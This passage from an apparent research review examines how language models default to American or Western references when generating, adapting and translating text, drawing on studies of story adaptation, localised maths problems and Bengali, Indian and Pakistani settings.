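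In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which cultures Gemma 2 9B defaults to. They fed the model statements about 22 countries and recorded which internal features became active for each country. They then gave it creative-writing prompts that named no country and checked which country's pattern of features each text most resembled. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of the texts and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. An even split would have given each country about 4.5%.

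The method has to match every text to a country, even a text with no cultural references. It might match a story about a walk in the rain to Britain simply because the story is in English. The list of 22 also includes England and Scotland separately from the United Kingdom, but not Pakistan or any country in sub-Saharan Africa. The figures are good evidence of an Anglophone lean in this older, fairly small model, but they don't count Western holidays or dishes in the texts.

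A test of a newer model gave less uniform results. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no named culture. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts in each of these six cases, 600 in all. For each concept, they measured how similar the sets were in meaning and tested whether the set with no named culture was closer to the American set than to each of the other four.

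Of those 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another country and 12 showed no significant difference. The default metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones, but those for success were closer to the Japanese ones. In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot breaks and the air inside rejoins the sky. Any general metaphor will be far from that image, which explains the result for India. The test therefore measures how distinctive the other countries' metaphors are as well as how American the default is.

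*Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling tool designed with professional writers, reports that several of these writers got white characters without asking for any. One had deliberately left out social markers and still found that "people were white and middle class." Another complained of Western names. These are a few people's impressions of their own sessions, but unlike the internal measurements, they concern characters in actual drafts.

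*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models mostly answer ordinary English questions in American English. Asking for British English reduces this tendency but doesn't always remove it. A model adapting a story for Pakistan could therefore get every dish right but still use the American word "sidewalk".

### Who gets called "traditional"

A default can also show in how a model describes the cultures it treats as exceptions. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete English sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 countries and regions. For an Algerian neighbour's dinner, the completion might be "couscous and Merguez sausages", "traditional Algerian cuisine" or "harira (a rich lentil soup)". Li and colleagues call the second and third completions marked, because they present the food as unusual.

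For clothing, GPT-4 marked nearly all its answers about African-Islamic countries and much of Asia with either the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. Because the count includes both, it overstates how often GPT-4 used "traditional" itself. Explanations in brackets were rarest for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries. On average, Mistral's answers were least marked for English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries. English-speaking countries are on the unmarked side every time, but the division isn't simply between the West and everyone else.

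The researchers also removed the neighbour's nationality and compared the new answers with the ones for each country. For GPT-4 and Mistral, the new answers overlapped most with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. The shared answers need not be distinctively Western. Mistral, for example, associated swimming with 46 nationalities. If a model gives a Norwegian neighbour ordinary hobbies and an Indian neighbour specifically Indian ones, ordinary hobbies for a neighbour of no stated nationality will resemble the Norwegian answers more closely.

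All of this was in English, and an English reader may need to be told what harira is. Naous and colleagues found a related pattern in Arabic when they asked models for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The stories about Arab characters used "poor" and adjectives suggesting tradition more often, while "wealthy" was more likely to appear in stories about Western characters. Many of the stories about Arab characters opened by saying that the character came from a poor and modest family. Arabic readers are generally familiar with Arab life, so the needs of a foreign audience can't explain these stories.

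This suggests that adaptations may have a fault that a count of Western references would miss. Suppose a version for children in Lahore has Amina's grandmother buy "traditional Pakistani sweets (mithai)" for Eid. Nothing in the phrase is American, but no Pakistani author would write it for Pakistani children, who already know what mithai is. The explanation shows that the sentence is addressed to other readers.

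### From free writing to translation

In free writing, a model has to invent everything from a short request, whereas in translation it has a source text and usually some indication of who the readers are. A model that omits the Mid-Autumn Festival from a list of Chinese holidays may still translate a sentence about the festival well, because the sentence already names it. Likewise, a model that lists only Chinese festivals should still write "Thanksgiving" when translating a news report about Thanksgiving.

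Adaptation is closer to free writing, since the model must come up with replacements. The text and the instruction can point to different cultures. The sentence about Emily's grandmother contains dollars, turkey, pumpkin pies and an American holiday, while Pakistan appears only in the instruction, as the readers' country. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word at the start of a question, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, greatly reduced the gap between questions with and without a stated country. Naous and colleagues found that placing Arab examples before a sentence lowered most models' bias scores, but that the label "[Arab]" had little effect.

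If concrete words influence a model more than a culture's name does, a source text full of American words could keep an adaptation American even when the user has named Pakistan. But in 2023, naming the culture was enough for ChatGPT's lists to score almost full marks. Free writing can't show which influence is stronger, because it never combines an American source text with a request for a Pakistani version.

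## What do models change when told to adapt a text for another country?

When researchers told models to adapt American texts for another country, most models replaced the obvious references. But many of the replacements either don't fit the story or represent only part of the target country. The newest models in the three main tests date from early 2025.

### *Friends* moves to India

Singh and colleagues asked three open models from Meta to adapt 1,110 conversations from *Friends* (11,812 lines) for an Indian audience while keeping them in English. They instructed the models to adapt foreign references, unfamiliar slang and taboo subjects, but to keep the characters' names and the number of lines. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, a Beatles concert becomes a concert by the Indian singer Shreya Ghoshal, the White House becomes the Red Fort, and a kiss becomes a handshake.

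Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, changed 45% of the 3,192 items that the annotators had marked. Of the two models released in 2024, Llama-3 8B changed 82.8% and Llama-3 70B changed 79.7%.

Not all of these retained items are American references. The annotators also marked swear words, sexual topics and jokes, and leaving a character "naked" in the Indian version is not evidence of a Western default. Other marked items, such as Superman and Porsche, are familiar to many Indians. The models changed a larger share of the least familiar items, as a human adapter would. With the same prompt and scripts, retention also fell by more than half between model generations, even in a newer model about a ninth of the size.

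The models also changed many items that nobody had marked. Mixtral, the LLM judge, counted 3,256 edits by Llama-2 70B, more than twice the number of marked items that Llama-2 70B had changed. In one conversation, Llama-3 8B renamed Monica Geller "Nalini Goyal", although the prompt said to keep the names. Singh and colleagues did not count how many of these extra edits inserted Western references.

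Many of the replacements worked well. Wendy's, an American hamburger chain, became Haldiram's, an Indian chain that sells snacks and sweets. The party game Twister became Antakshari, a singing game, and a holiday in Florida became one in Goa. Llama-3 8B changed "dehydrated Japanese noodles" to Maggi. Because Maggi is a Swiss brand, that edit would be counted as a Western insertion if references were classified by country of origin, even though Maggi instant noodles are ordinary food in India.

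Other replacements make no sense. In one scene, Monica asks a man who can't get his words out whether he wants to spell them with noodles. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 8B changed the noodles to naan, a flatbread, and Llama-3 70B changed them to gulab jamun, which are round sweets in syrup. Neither food is suited to spelling words, so the joke no longer works. Elsewhere, Llama-2 70B had Monica suggest breaking a woman's bindi, the small mark worn on the forehead. These mistakes fall outside the categories of retention, insertion, relabelling and misattribution, because the new items really are Indian.

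A model can also replace each reference with a suitable equivalent and still spoil the line. Joey explains that Chandler's old roommate was Jewish and that these are the only candles in the flat, so he wishes everyone a happy Chanukah. Llama-3 70B made the roommate Hindu, the candles diyas (small oil lamps) and the holiday Diwali. In the original, Joey has to explain why the friends happen to have another religion's candles. In India, where most people are Hindu, a Hindu roommate's diyas need no explanation.

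Mixtral rated more than 99% of each model's edits as correct. But Singh and colleagues conclude that models often struggle to reason about cultural objects and that their adaptations often harm the original message. Either such mistakes are rarer than this conclusion implies or Mixtral missed many of them. Human raters checked Mixtral's scores for whole dialogues but not for individual edits, so their agreement with Mixtral doesn't show which is true.

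### More localisation, more stereotypes

The table gives Mixtral's average ratings of whole dialogues, out of 5. For stereotyping, 1 is the best score.

| Model | Localisation | Stereotyping | Naturalness | Preservation of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 3.53 | 1.18 | 4.32 | 4.56 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.36 | 1.62 | 3.97 | 4.03 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.44 | 1.37 | 4.05 | 4.27 |

Llama-2 70B localised least and did best on the other three measures. Its dialogues with more localisation also had more stereotyping and sounded less natural, and both correlations were statistically significant. The simplest explanation is that a model that changes little has few chances to make the text worse.

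Stereotypes appear in the models' Indian versions of a conversation about Monica, who is seeing a man known as Paul the Wine Guy. All three models renamed him Rohan and replaced the reference to wine. Llama-2 70B made him "the Yoga Guy", Llama-3 8B "the IT guy" and Llama-3 70B "the Cafe Owner". Mixtral's instructions list work in IT support as one of the stereotypes about Indians. Llama-2 70B also turned an idiom about Paul's love life, "no snap in his turtle", into "no spark in his chakra". Llama-3 8B changed the plot by having Monica's friend guess that Monica got married, rather than that she had sex.

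The trade-off varies between models, though. Llama-3 70B localised slightly more than Llama-3 8B with less stereotyping, and its more localised dialogues were no less natural than the rest. A character in Mumbai, for example, can be a café owner instead of a yoga teacher, which is just as plausible and much less of a cliché.

The evidence for a link between localisation and stereotyping is also weak. The average stereotyping scores are all close to 1, which means Mixtral rated most dialogues as having little or no stereotyping. It rated localisation and stereotyping in a single answer, and how Indian a dialogue seemed may have influenced both ratings. Human raters agreed only moderately with its stereotyping ratings.

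### Which India?

A text can be full of Indian references and still draw on only a few parts of India. Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) tested this in *DIWALI* with a list of 8,817 Indian items, sorted into 17 types and assigned to the country's 28 states and eight union territories. Food is the largest type (1,419 items), followed by dance forms (1,105). The others include festivals, jewellery, textiles, games and people's names.

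The researchers first asked GPT-4o for items, but the results came from Wikipedia, which covers India unevenly. They then combined the model with web searches of each state's official culture and tourism sites. One researcher checked every entry by hand, opening its source link and then looking for a second source, usually a government website. This check removed errors like those they found in an older, automatically collected list, which gave "Nepal" as an Indian ritual and the kimono as Indian clothing.

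Seven small open models then adapted American maths problems, everyday dialogues and short stories for India. Each model also had to list what it had replaced, and a program looked up the replacements:

> adaptation score = replacements found on the list / all replacements

If a model changes muffins, Christmas and beer to parathas, Diwali and ginseng, the score is 2/3, because ginseng isn't on the list. The formula includes only items the model changed, so the score can't detect references the model kept. A version that changes Emily to Priya and keeps the Thanksgiving turkey would score 100%.

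Human ratings suggest that the omission matters. Five raters, each from a different part of India, scored 50 adapted maths problems per model from 0 to 5 for cultural relevance. Llama-3.2 1B had the largest share of exact matches with the list but the lowest average rating, 0.75, while Gemma-2 9B had the smallest share and the second-highest rating, 2.53, behind Llama-3.1 8B at 2.68. A score of 2 means that the model changed only proper nouns, and 3 means that it also changed some of the context. Raters were told to give full marks to a names-only change where nothing else needed adapting, such as in a problem about hours of sleep, so the low averages suggest that the models left American or otherwise unsuitable details around the new names.

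Sahoo and colleagues also mapped the replacements by state. When Gemma-2 2B replaced food, its choices came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. The list has more food items from the eight northeastern states (282) than from those four (172), so its coverage doesn't explain the gap. The researchers report similar imbalances for the other 16 types.

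Their prompt may have contributed, however, because its example changes John to Ramesh and muffins to parathas, a flatbread most closely associated with northern India. Some of the regional mapping is also arbitrary, since people eat laddoos, which are round sweets, in most of the country. Replacing an American dish with a Punjabi one would be misattribution if the request had named Assam, but not if the request specified only "Indian culture". Still, a child in Assam who reads hundreds of such problems may never come across a local dish.

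The examples also include relabelling, where a model swaps in an Indian food but keeps details that make sense only for the American one. One problem describes a contest to eat fruit roll-ups, an American snack sold as flat strips of dried fruit. The contestants unroll theirs and measure their width and length. Gemma-2 9B replaced the roll-ups with laddoos but kept the measurements, so one contestant's snack is two laddoos wide and 24 long. Mistral 7B had the contestants unroll jalebis, which are coils of fried batter.

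Sahoo and colleagues use a stricter standard than this in another example. The original problem has Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday. Llama-3.1 8B changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali, and the researchers object that selling CDs has no meaningful connection with the festival. They also fault Gemma-2 9B for leaving the day as Tuesday, although Tuesday isn't specifically American and the problem didn't need a festival. They want a deeper adaptation to show a scene that belongs to its occasion, such as a family in Bengal going from one decorated shrine to the next during Durga Puja. That standard makes much more sense for a story about a holiday than for a math problem about selling DVDs.

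### From fish and chips to punctuality

*XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests manners and values as well as the most visible parts of a culture, such as food, festivals and names. It uses three levels of culture that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in the 1970s. Visible culture includes foods such as fish and chips. Semi-visible culture covers customs and manners, such as saying grace before dinner. Invisible culture consists of beliefs and assumptions, such as the value Americans place on punctuality.

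The researchers collected 1,098 items, nearly all American or British, and had three language models write an everyday sentence around each one. Native speakers then supplied equivalents for Chinese, Arabic and the Bengali cultures of Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. In "We're decorating the house for Halloween", Halloween becomes the Lantern Festival in Chinese, Eid or Ramadan in Arabic, Durga Puja in West Bengal and Eid al-Fitr in Bangladesh. The paper reports 4,136 parallel sentences, although the abstract of its first version gives 4,900.

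The eight models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to find the culture-specific item in a sentence, fill in the item when it was missing, and replace a marked item with one that suits another culture. The table averages the eight models' scores on the first two tasks, with partial credit for near misses.

| Type of item | Example | Finding it | Filling it in |
|---|---|---|---|
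| Stereotypes | helicopter parents | 75% | 75% |
| Sports traditions | Little League games | 64% | 61% |
| Workplace culture | business cards | 63% | 70% |
| Social traditions | Hogmanay | 60% | 80% |
| Cultural references | Fahrenheit | 56% | 80% |
| Values | protecting wild horses | 55% | 80% |
| Etiquette | thanking a stranger | 43% | 72% |

Kabir and colleagues highlight the models' weakness on etiquette and cultural references. Etiquette is clearly the hardest type to find, but values are about as hard as references. With exact matching, the models found 56% to 75% of food and drink items, but only 19% to 33% of etiquette items, such as not asking about someone's weight.

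A model that doesn't notice a custom will probably leave it in the adapted text. In a story for Pakistan, it might replace the turkey and the pies but leave Emily calling her grandmother by her first name, which is much harder to notice than a leftover mention of Thanksgiving. Some of the low scores may come from the labels, however. In a sentence about a man who thanks a stranger for holding the lift, the item to find is "thanked". People thank strangers in many countries, so a model could reasonably decide that nothing in the sentence is specific to the West.

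Kabir and colleagues also conclude that models are better at supplying Western items than at noticing them. In the table, this holds for five of the seven types. The scores are level for stereotypes, and the models were slightly better at finding sports traditions than at filling them in. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the program gave partial credit for similar spelling when models had to find items and for similar meaning when they had to fill them in. With exact matching, all eight models did better at finding items, but that method is harsh on filling in, since a blank can have several good answers. Three of the models had also written the test sentences and may find it easier to fill gaps in their own prose.

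For the adaptation task, a program measured how similar each replacement was to the native speakers' answer. For Arabic culture, the models averaged 30% when writing in English and 66% when writing in Arabic. For Chinese culture, the average rose from 35% in English to 72% in Chinese. The Bengali scores rose less, from about 30% to 44%. Kabir and colleagues take this to mean that models adapt better in the target language. The comparison is doubtful because the program used a different language model to measure similarity in each language, so a score of 60% in Arabic may not represent the same degree of similarity as 60% in English.

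A low score doesn't show why a model lost points. It could have kept Halloween, picked the wrong festival, or picked a good festival that the native speakers didn't choose. The researchers note that a "long drive" to relax could stay as it is in Bengali or become a rickshaw ride with street food, but the program compares each answer with only one solution. The models also had to name their methods, and the one they named most often was substituting an equivalent from the target culture. If those reports are accurate, keeping the original reference was not their usual response to a marked item.

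### Puja or Eid?

The Bengali results show a bias among local cultures rather than toward the West. About 71% of Bengali speakers are Muslim, yet when models replaced Christmas or Halloween, they often chose Puja, a Hindu festival, over Eid. For "brother" they preferred *dada*, which Kabir and colleagues associate with West Bengal and with Hindus, over *bhai*. Only about 38% of Bengali speakers live in West Bengal, while 59% live in Bangladesh.

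The models' replacements were only slightly closer to the West Bengal answers than to the Bangladesh ones. Kabir and colleagues compared the replacements with the native speakers' answers for each region, in English and in Bengali, which gives 16 comparisons. In five of them, the replacements were significantly closer to the West Bengal answers, by 1.2 to 3 points out of 100. The researchers stress that every significant difference favours West Bengal, but their one-sided test could only detect differences in that direction. The raw figures are better evidence, with 13 of the 16 favouring West Bengal and the other three favouring Bangladesh by less than half a point.

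The prompt asked the models to adapt each sentence to "Bengali" society without naming the readers' country. Replacing Christmas with Puja is misattribution for a Muslim family in Dhaka, but nothing in the prompt placed the reader there. The models defaulted to the smaller, Hindu community, much as a model writing in English may default to an American reader when no country is named. The answer key also simplifies by pairing West Bengal with Durga Puja and Bangladesh with Eid, although more than a quarter of West Bengal's people are Muslim.

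### When a recipe changes too much

Recipes are a useful test because a cook can replace some ingredients but must keep others for the dish to remain recognisable. In 2024, Cao and colleagues proposed a task in which language models translate and adapt recipes between the cuisines of Chinese and English speakers. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) compares recipes people adapted for another country with recipes models wrote, and measures how many of the original cuisine's characteristic ingredients each version keeps.

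The human adaptations kept more of the dish's core ingredients than the models' recipes did. Judged by their ingredients, they still resembled the cuisine of the dish's country of origin more than any other. In the Jamaican example, the model used many ingredients from Jamaican cooking, while the human recipe balanced the two cuisines. The models also misattributed recipes, making mistakes about countries in their titles.

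Models may also repeat themselves when they adapt many recipes for the same country. *Culinary Crossroads* (2025), a system that adapts recipes to Spanish cuisine, prompts the model to make each new recipe different from those on a list of earlier ones.

In the Jamaican example, the model replaced what it should have kept, which is the opposite fault from retention. An edit rate like the one for *Friends* would probably rank the model above the human cook.

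## How much of the American original survives in adapted maths problems?

Someone adapting a maths problem for another country has to keep the numbers and the calculation, but can change the names, shops, food and money. Suchdev and Lovato tested how many of these details three commercial models would change. Theirs is the most direct study of what models keep from an American text when the user names a different audience.

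The researchers chose 60 problems with plenty of cultural detail from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 English word problems for primary school. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in their mid-2025 versions, each adapted all 60 into seven languages: Italian and Sicilian for pupils in Italy, Sindhi and Urdu for those in Pakistan, and Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi for those in India. That made 1,260 texts. The English problems contain 309 references that a translator might change, about five per problem. The researchers followed each reference through all 21 combinations of language and model, which gave 6,489 cases.

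Suchdev and Lovato told the model to act as an elementary school maths teacher in the named country. They asked for a translation adapted "so that it fits the cultural context of students" there, and left the model to decide which details to change. They tested only this wording. The model might have kept fewer American details if the prompt had mentioned holidays, school grades and units of measurement.

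### What changed and what stayed

In one problem, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon $5.00 for her first lost tooth and $1.00 for each of the next three. Claude's Sicilian version renames her Carmela and changes the dollars to euros, but it keeps the tooth fairy (*Fatina di li denti*) and the amounts, so the arithmetic is unchanged.

Overall, the models preserved roughly a quarter of the references. This estimate uses the shares that Suchdev and Lovato publish for separate types of reference, which cover about 85% of the cases. The models replaced nearly all names and references to money, but preserved nearly two-fifths of the other references.

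The table shows some of the larger categories and a few extreme ones. The balance is the share localised minus the share preserved. Each English mention corresponds to 21 adapted versions.

| Type of reference | English mentions | Preserved | Localised | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 2 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Currency names | 5 | 0% | 94% | 0.94 |
| People's names | 56 | 4% | 96% | 0.92 |
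| Food items | 6 | 8% | 87% | 0.79 |
| Clothing | 8 | 33% | 58% | 0.25 |
| Baked goods | 9 | 6% | 19% | 0.13 |
| Measurement units | 16 | 45% | 38% | −0.06 |
| Shops | 10 | 42% | 29% | −0.13 |
| Occupations | 10 | 52% | 30% | −0.23 |
| Life events, such as weddings | 5 | 93% | 4% | −0.90 |
| Roles, such as "student" | 5 | 99% | 1% | −0.98 |
| Meal types, such as "breakfast" | 1 | 100% | 0% | −1.00 |

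The result for names is reliable because it is based on 56 mentions. The extreme balances of −1.00 for meal types, vehicle parts and plants are much less reliable, because each category has only one mention in the English problems. The models kept the one meal 21 times, which is little evidence of how they treat meals in general.

Most of what survived isn't particularly American. Pakistani children eat breakfast and go to weddings, so those words didn't need to change. Measurement units matter more, because miles and pounds would be American remnants in a country that teaches the metric system. The published totals don't separate such units from ones the children already use.

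The study also doesn't publish the balance between preserving and localising for holidays, although its coding scheme has a category for them. The nearest category is "events", with four mentions, of which the models preserved 24% and localised 37%. The study therefore provides an instructive example for holidays but no rate.

Suchdev and Lovato report that the models kept "third-graders" in every language, not just in the texts for Pakistan, although Indian children of that age attend Standard 3 and Italian children attend *terza elementare*. This is a mild case of retention, since a Pakistani child would easily guess what "third grade" means. An Italian speaker needs to check the Italian part of the claim, because the researchers relied on back-translations and Google Translate could well turn a correct *terza elementare* into "third grade".

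American references can disappear without local ones replacing them, as happened with most baked goods. The models kept only 6% of these and localised 19%. In the remaining three-quarters of cases, they used a broader word, switched to a different kind of thing or left the item out. Changing "muffins" to "snacks", for example, removes a word the child may not know but doesn't make the problem any more Pakistani.

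### Do different models make the same changes?

For each reference in each language, Suchdev and Lovato compared what the three models had done. All three made the same kind of change in 62.5% of these comparisons. They matched in both the kind of change and the wording in only 33.5%. In an Italian text, for example, one model might replace Sarah with Giulia, another with Sofia and the third with Chiara.

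Even the 33.5% figure overstates how often the three models chose the same replacement, because it includes cases where all three kept the original word, such as "breakfast".

Claude localised items most often, GPT-4.1 preserved them most often, and Gemini was the most likely to replace an item with a different type of item. These tendencies appeared in all seven languages. Claude and GPT-4.1 were the most similar pair. They made the same kind of change in 77% of comparisons and used the same wording in 49.7%. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were the least similar, at 71.5% and 43.4%.

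Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision. In their slides on the study, they say the models are not stable, because the models disagree 67% of the time. They are more careful in the paper, where they accept that several replacements can be equally good. Giulia and Sofia, for example, are both ordinary names for an Italian girl.

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.7, and compared only one version of each text per model. Claude might have picked Giulia in one run and Sofia in the next. Without several runs of each model, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Chance is less likely to explain why some models changed more than others, because those differences recur across languages. A publisher who switched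 from Claude to GPT-4.1 would probably find more of the American original left in the text.

### The same few names

A worksheet without American references can still be monotonous. By Suchdev and Lovato's entropy measure, the adapted problems were less varied than the English ones in all 21 combinations of language and model. The table shows the average loss of entropy, in bits.

| Language | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
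|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.286 |
| Sindhi | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.289 |
| Bengali | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.265 |
| Hindi | 0.177 | 0.101 | 0.296 |
| Italian | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.139 |
| Punjabi | 0.187 | 0.140 | 0.192 |
| Sicilian | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.062 |

The two Pakistani languages lost the most. Gemini had the largest loss, in Hindi, and the smallest, in Sicilian. Only its losses in Italian and Sicilian are small enough to be due to chance.

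Most of this comes from people's names, which lost 2.64 bits, equivalent to going from 50 equally common names to eight. Each figure in the table averages 26 broad categories, so names alone account for about half of the typical loss.

The design of the test probably encouraged this repetition. Each prompt contained a single problem, so the model had no record of the names it had already used, such as Amina. If it picks a very likely name each time, the same few names will recur. A teacher writing a worksheet would notice the repetition, though perhaps not always. Suchdev and Lovato didn't have teachers adapt the same problems, so there is no human figure for comparison. They also chose the English problems to cover 52 categories of cultural reference, which probably made the originals more varied than an ordinary worksheet.

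The evidence that the models narrowed the culture is weaker for categories other than names. The variety of money terms fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but a correct adaptation should also reduce it. If the English problems mix dollars, cents and dollar signs, the Pakistani ones should mostly use rupees.

Life events had the second-largest loss, at 0.59 bits, even though the models preserved 93% of them. Leaving words unchanged can't have reduced their variety much, so the loss more likely came from near-synonyms such as "wedding" and "marriage" becoming the same word in translation or back-translation.

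Repeating the same Pakistani name is different from defaulting to Western references, but the two may have a similar cause. A model may reuse a name because it is the most probable one within Pakistan, just as it may assume an American reader because that is the most probable reader overall.

### An egg hunt on Eid

One of the English problems includes an Easter egg hunt, which models turned into an "egg search competition on Eid" in the Urdu and Sindhi versions. Egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. Suchdev and Lovato suggest that the models replaced a Western holiday with a local one but lacked information about how people celebrate it.

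The adapted problem relabels Easter as the Muslim festival of Eid but keeps the Western egg hunt from the American source. "Eid" is a correct local equivalent for "Easter" on its own, so the error is in combining it with the egg hunt.

The model may have kept the eggs because the problem involves counting them. But it could have replaced them with banknotes, which are just as easy to add up. Pakistani children usually get *Eidi*, small gifts of money from older relatives, on Eid.

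Some Pakistanis even play a game with eggs at Eid. A photograph in Dawn's *Yes, its still Eid in Pakistan* (2011) shows egg fighting in Quetta, in which each player taps a hard-boiled egg against other people's and tries to keep it from breaking. Aaj News' *Traditional game of egg fight in Balochistan on Eid* describes the same custom and mentions players who bring 26 eggs. An adapter who knew about it could write:

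> Bilal took 26 boiled eggs to an egg fight on Eid. Nine of them broke. How many did he have left?

The problem keeps the eggs and the subtraction, and nothing in it is American. It would suit children in Quetta better than children in Karachi, many of whom may never have seen egg fighting. But there is little reason to think the models' output refers to this game, since a search for eggs is plainly the Easter activity.

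The egg hunt comes from one problem, which three models each adapted in two languages, so it can appear in at most six of the 1,260 texts. It is unknown how many other activities the models put at the wrong festival, because Suchdev and Lovato's labels don't record appropriateness.

### Rupees or taka?

The Bengali texts appear to contain a different kind of error, because they often refer to Bangladesh although the prompt placed the teacher in India. Suchdev and Lovato counted 77 uses of the Bangladeshi taka among 101 mentions of currency (76%) in these texts, whereas the Hindi texts for India used Indian rupees every time. One Bengali text also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

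If the models did use Bangladesh's currency, they followed the language of the text rather than the country in the prompt. Most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, and Bengali writing about money presumably mentions that country's currency more often than India's. This would be a default, much like assuming that a person who writes in English is American, but not a Western one, because the models would have replaced dollars with the currency of the wrong South Asian country.

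But the count probably overstates it. *Taka* is also the general Bengali word for money, and people in the Indian states of West Bengal and Tripura use it for the Indian rupee. A child in Kolkata who reads that a pencil costs ten taka will understand ten rupees. The taka sign, ৳, also sometimes stands for the Indian rupee in Bengali text.

Neither annotator knew Bengali, though they consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases. The comparison with Hindi doesn't settle the question, because the Hindi word for the currency is "rupee". A Bengali reader would have to check the 77 cases for anything that places the story in Bangladesh.

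The anthem is better evidence, but it is only one song in one text, and it has a history in both India and Bangladesh. Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Calcutta, wrote it decades before Bangladesh existed.

Kabir and colleagues found a slight lean in the opposite direction, towards West Bengal, when their prompt said only "Bengali". The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so both results could be right. They are easier to reconcile if most uses of "taka" in the maths problems were just the ordinary Bengali word for rupees. Suchdev and Lovato plan to survey native speakers of all seven languages, which should help to resolve this.

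Suchdev and Lovato compared how often the models preserved, localised or otherwise changed each type of reference, and found similar patterns for languages from the same country. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, Urdu and Sindhi were 0.18 apart, Italian and Sicilian 0.23, and the three Indian languages 0.23 to 0.25. European and South Asian languages were 0.30 to 0.39 apart. They conclude that the models have learned region-specific patterns, although naming the country in the prompt could produce the same grouping. The comparison also ignores what replaced each reference, so it can't distinguish taka from rupees.

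### Changing only the names and the money

One way to avoid mismatches such as an egg hunt on Eid is to leave holidays unchanged. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) localised GSM8K problems in 18 languages, nearly all of them African, by replacing only people's names, organisations and currencies.

Their method gives the language model very little freedom:

1. A model finds the names, organisations and currencies in the English problem.
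2. A program looks up replacements in a list that volunteers compiled for each language.
3. The program puts the replacements into the English text.
4. The model makes the same edits in an existing translation, without translating the sentence again.
5. The program checks the result. If an original name is still there, or the text has changed too much, it returns the plain translation instead.

In the Swahili example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. After localisation, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings. The calculation is unchanged, but 100 shillings is worth less than a dollar in Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda, so it is a strange loan to charge interest on. Carmela's five euros in the Sicilian problem don't raise this difficulty because a euro is worth about as much as a dollar. Keeping the original number can make the story absurd when the new currency is rupees or shillings.

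Azime and colleagues left food and animals alone because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context. Their adapted problems therefore keep the American setting, apart from details such as names and currency. If Emily's grandmother appeared in their data, she would get a new name and pay in shillings, but she would still be buying turkey for Thanksgiving. About 14% of their test problems contained no name, organisation or currency, so the method left them unchanged.

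Sahoo and colleagues had human raters score adaptations out of 5. A version with absurd elements that misrepresent the culture scores 1, and a version that changes only the proper nouns scores 2. By that standard, an egg hunt on Eid is worse than an adaptation that leaves the holiday unchanged. That seems right for a classroom, because a teacher can explain an Easter egg hunt as something children do in America, but Eid egg hunts don't exist.

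The method sometimes mislabelled an organisation as a person when its name included a person's name, as in "Dr. Wertz's School", and it could wrongly turn a school into another kind of organisation. Azime and colleagues recommend it mainly for producing extra training data, and they want more problems that start from the daily life of the target community. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025), other researchers relied more on human checking, with trained annotators reviewing the meaning and the numbers in 7,914 problems adapted for six cultural settings.

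Azime and colleagues also tried just asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate each problem and replace the names, organisations and currencies. The model often returned an ordinary translation that kept the English names. Suchdev and Lovato found that names were kept much less often. The three models they tested replaced 96% of people's names without being told to change any.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which may explain part of the difference. Ewe and Twi, two of the African languages, also have far less text online than Hindi or Italian, so a model may know fewer suitable names. The prompt could also have mattered, because Azime and colleagues let the model keep a name that had no direct equivalent or was already culturally neutral. A model might reasonably keep "Benedict" for a country with many Christians.

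Running both prompts on the same models and languages would separate these explanations. Nobody appears to have done that, or to have repeated Suchdev and Lovato's test on models released since mid-2025.

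## What do models do with cultural references in ordinary translation?

Ordinary translation is meant to leave a story in its original setting, so keeping a Western reference is usually correct. This makes a Western default much harder to detect here than in an adapted maths problem.

How hard it is to tell whether a model defaults to Western references depends on the direction of translation. A model that keeps Thanksgiving in an Urdu translation may simply be following its source. A model that changes the Mid-Autumn Festival to Thanksgiving when translating a Chinese story into English may be defaulting to a Western reference, or it may be adapting the story for readers who happen to be Western. Only a translation between two non-Western cultures separates these explanations. If Thanksgiving replaced the Mid-Autumn Festival in a Japanese translation of the same story, neither the source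 nor the intended readers would explain the change.

### Marketing emails out of English

Van Doren and colleagues' February 2026 study of marketing emails falls somewhere between translation and localisation. They told seven models, mostly from 2025, to translate each email "for use in" a named country, and asked the 75 native speakers how well the result suited local traditions. But the content of the emails limits what a translator can change. One advertises Valentine's Day gift boxes from a cheese shop that delivers throughout New York City, so a version that moved the shop to Karachi would be false.

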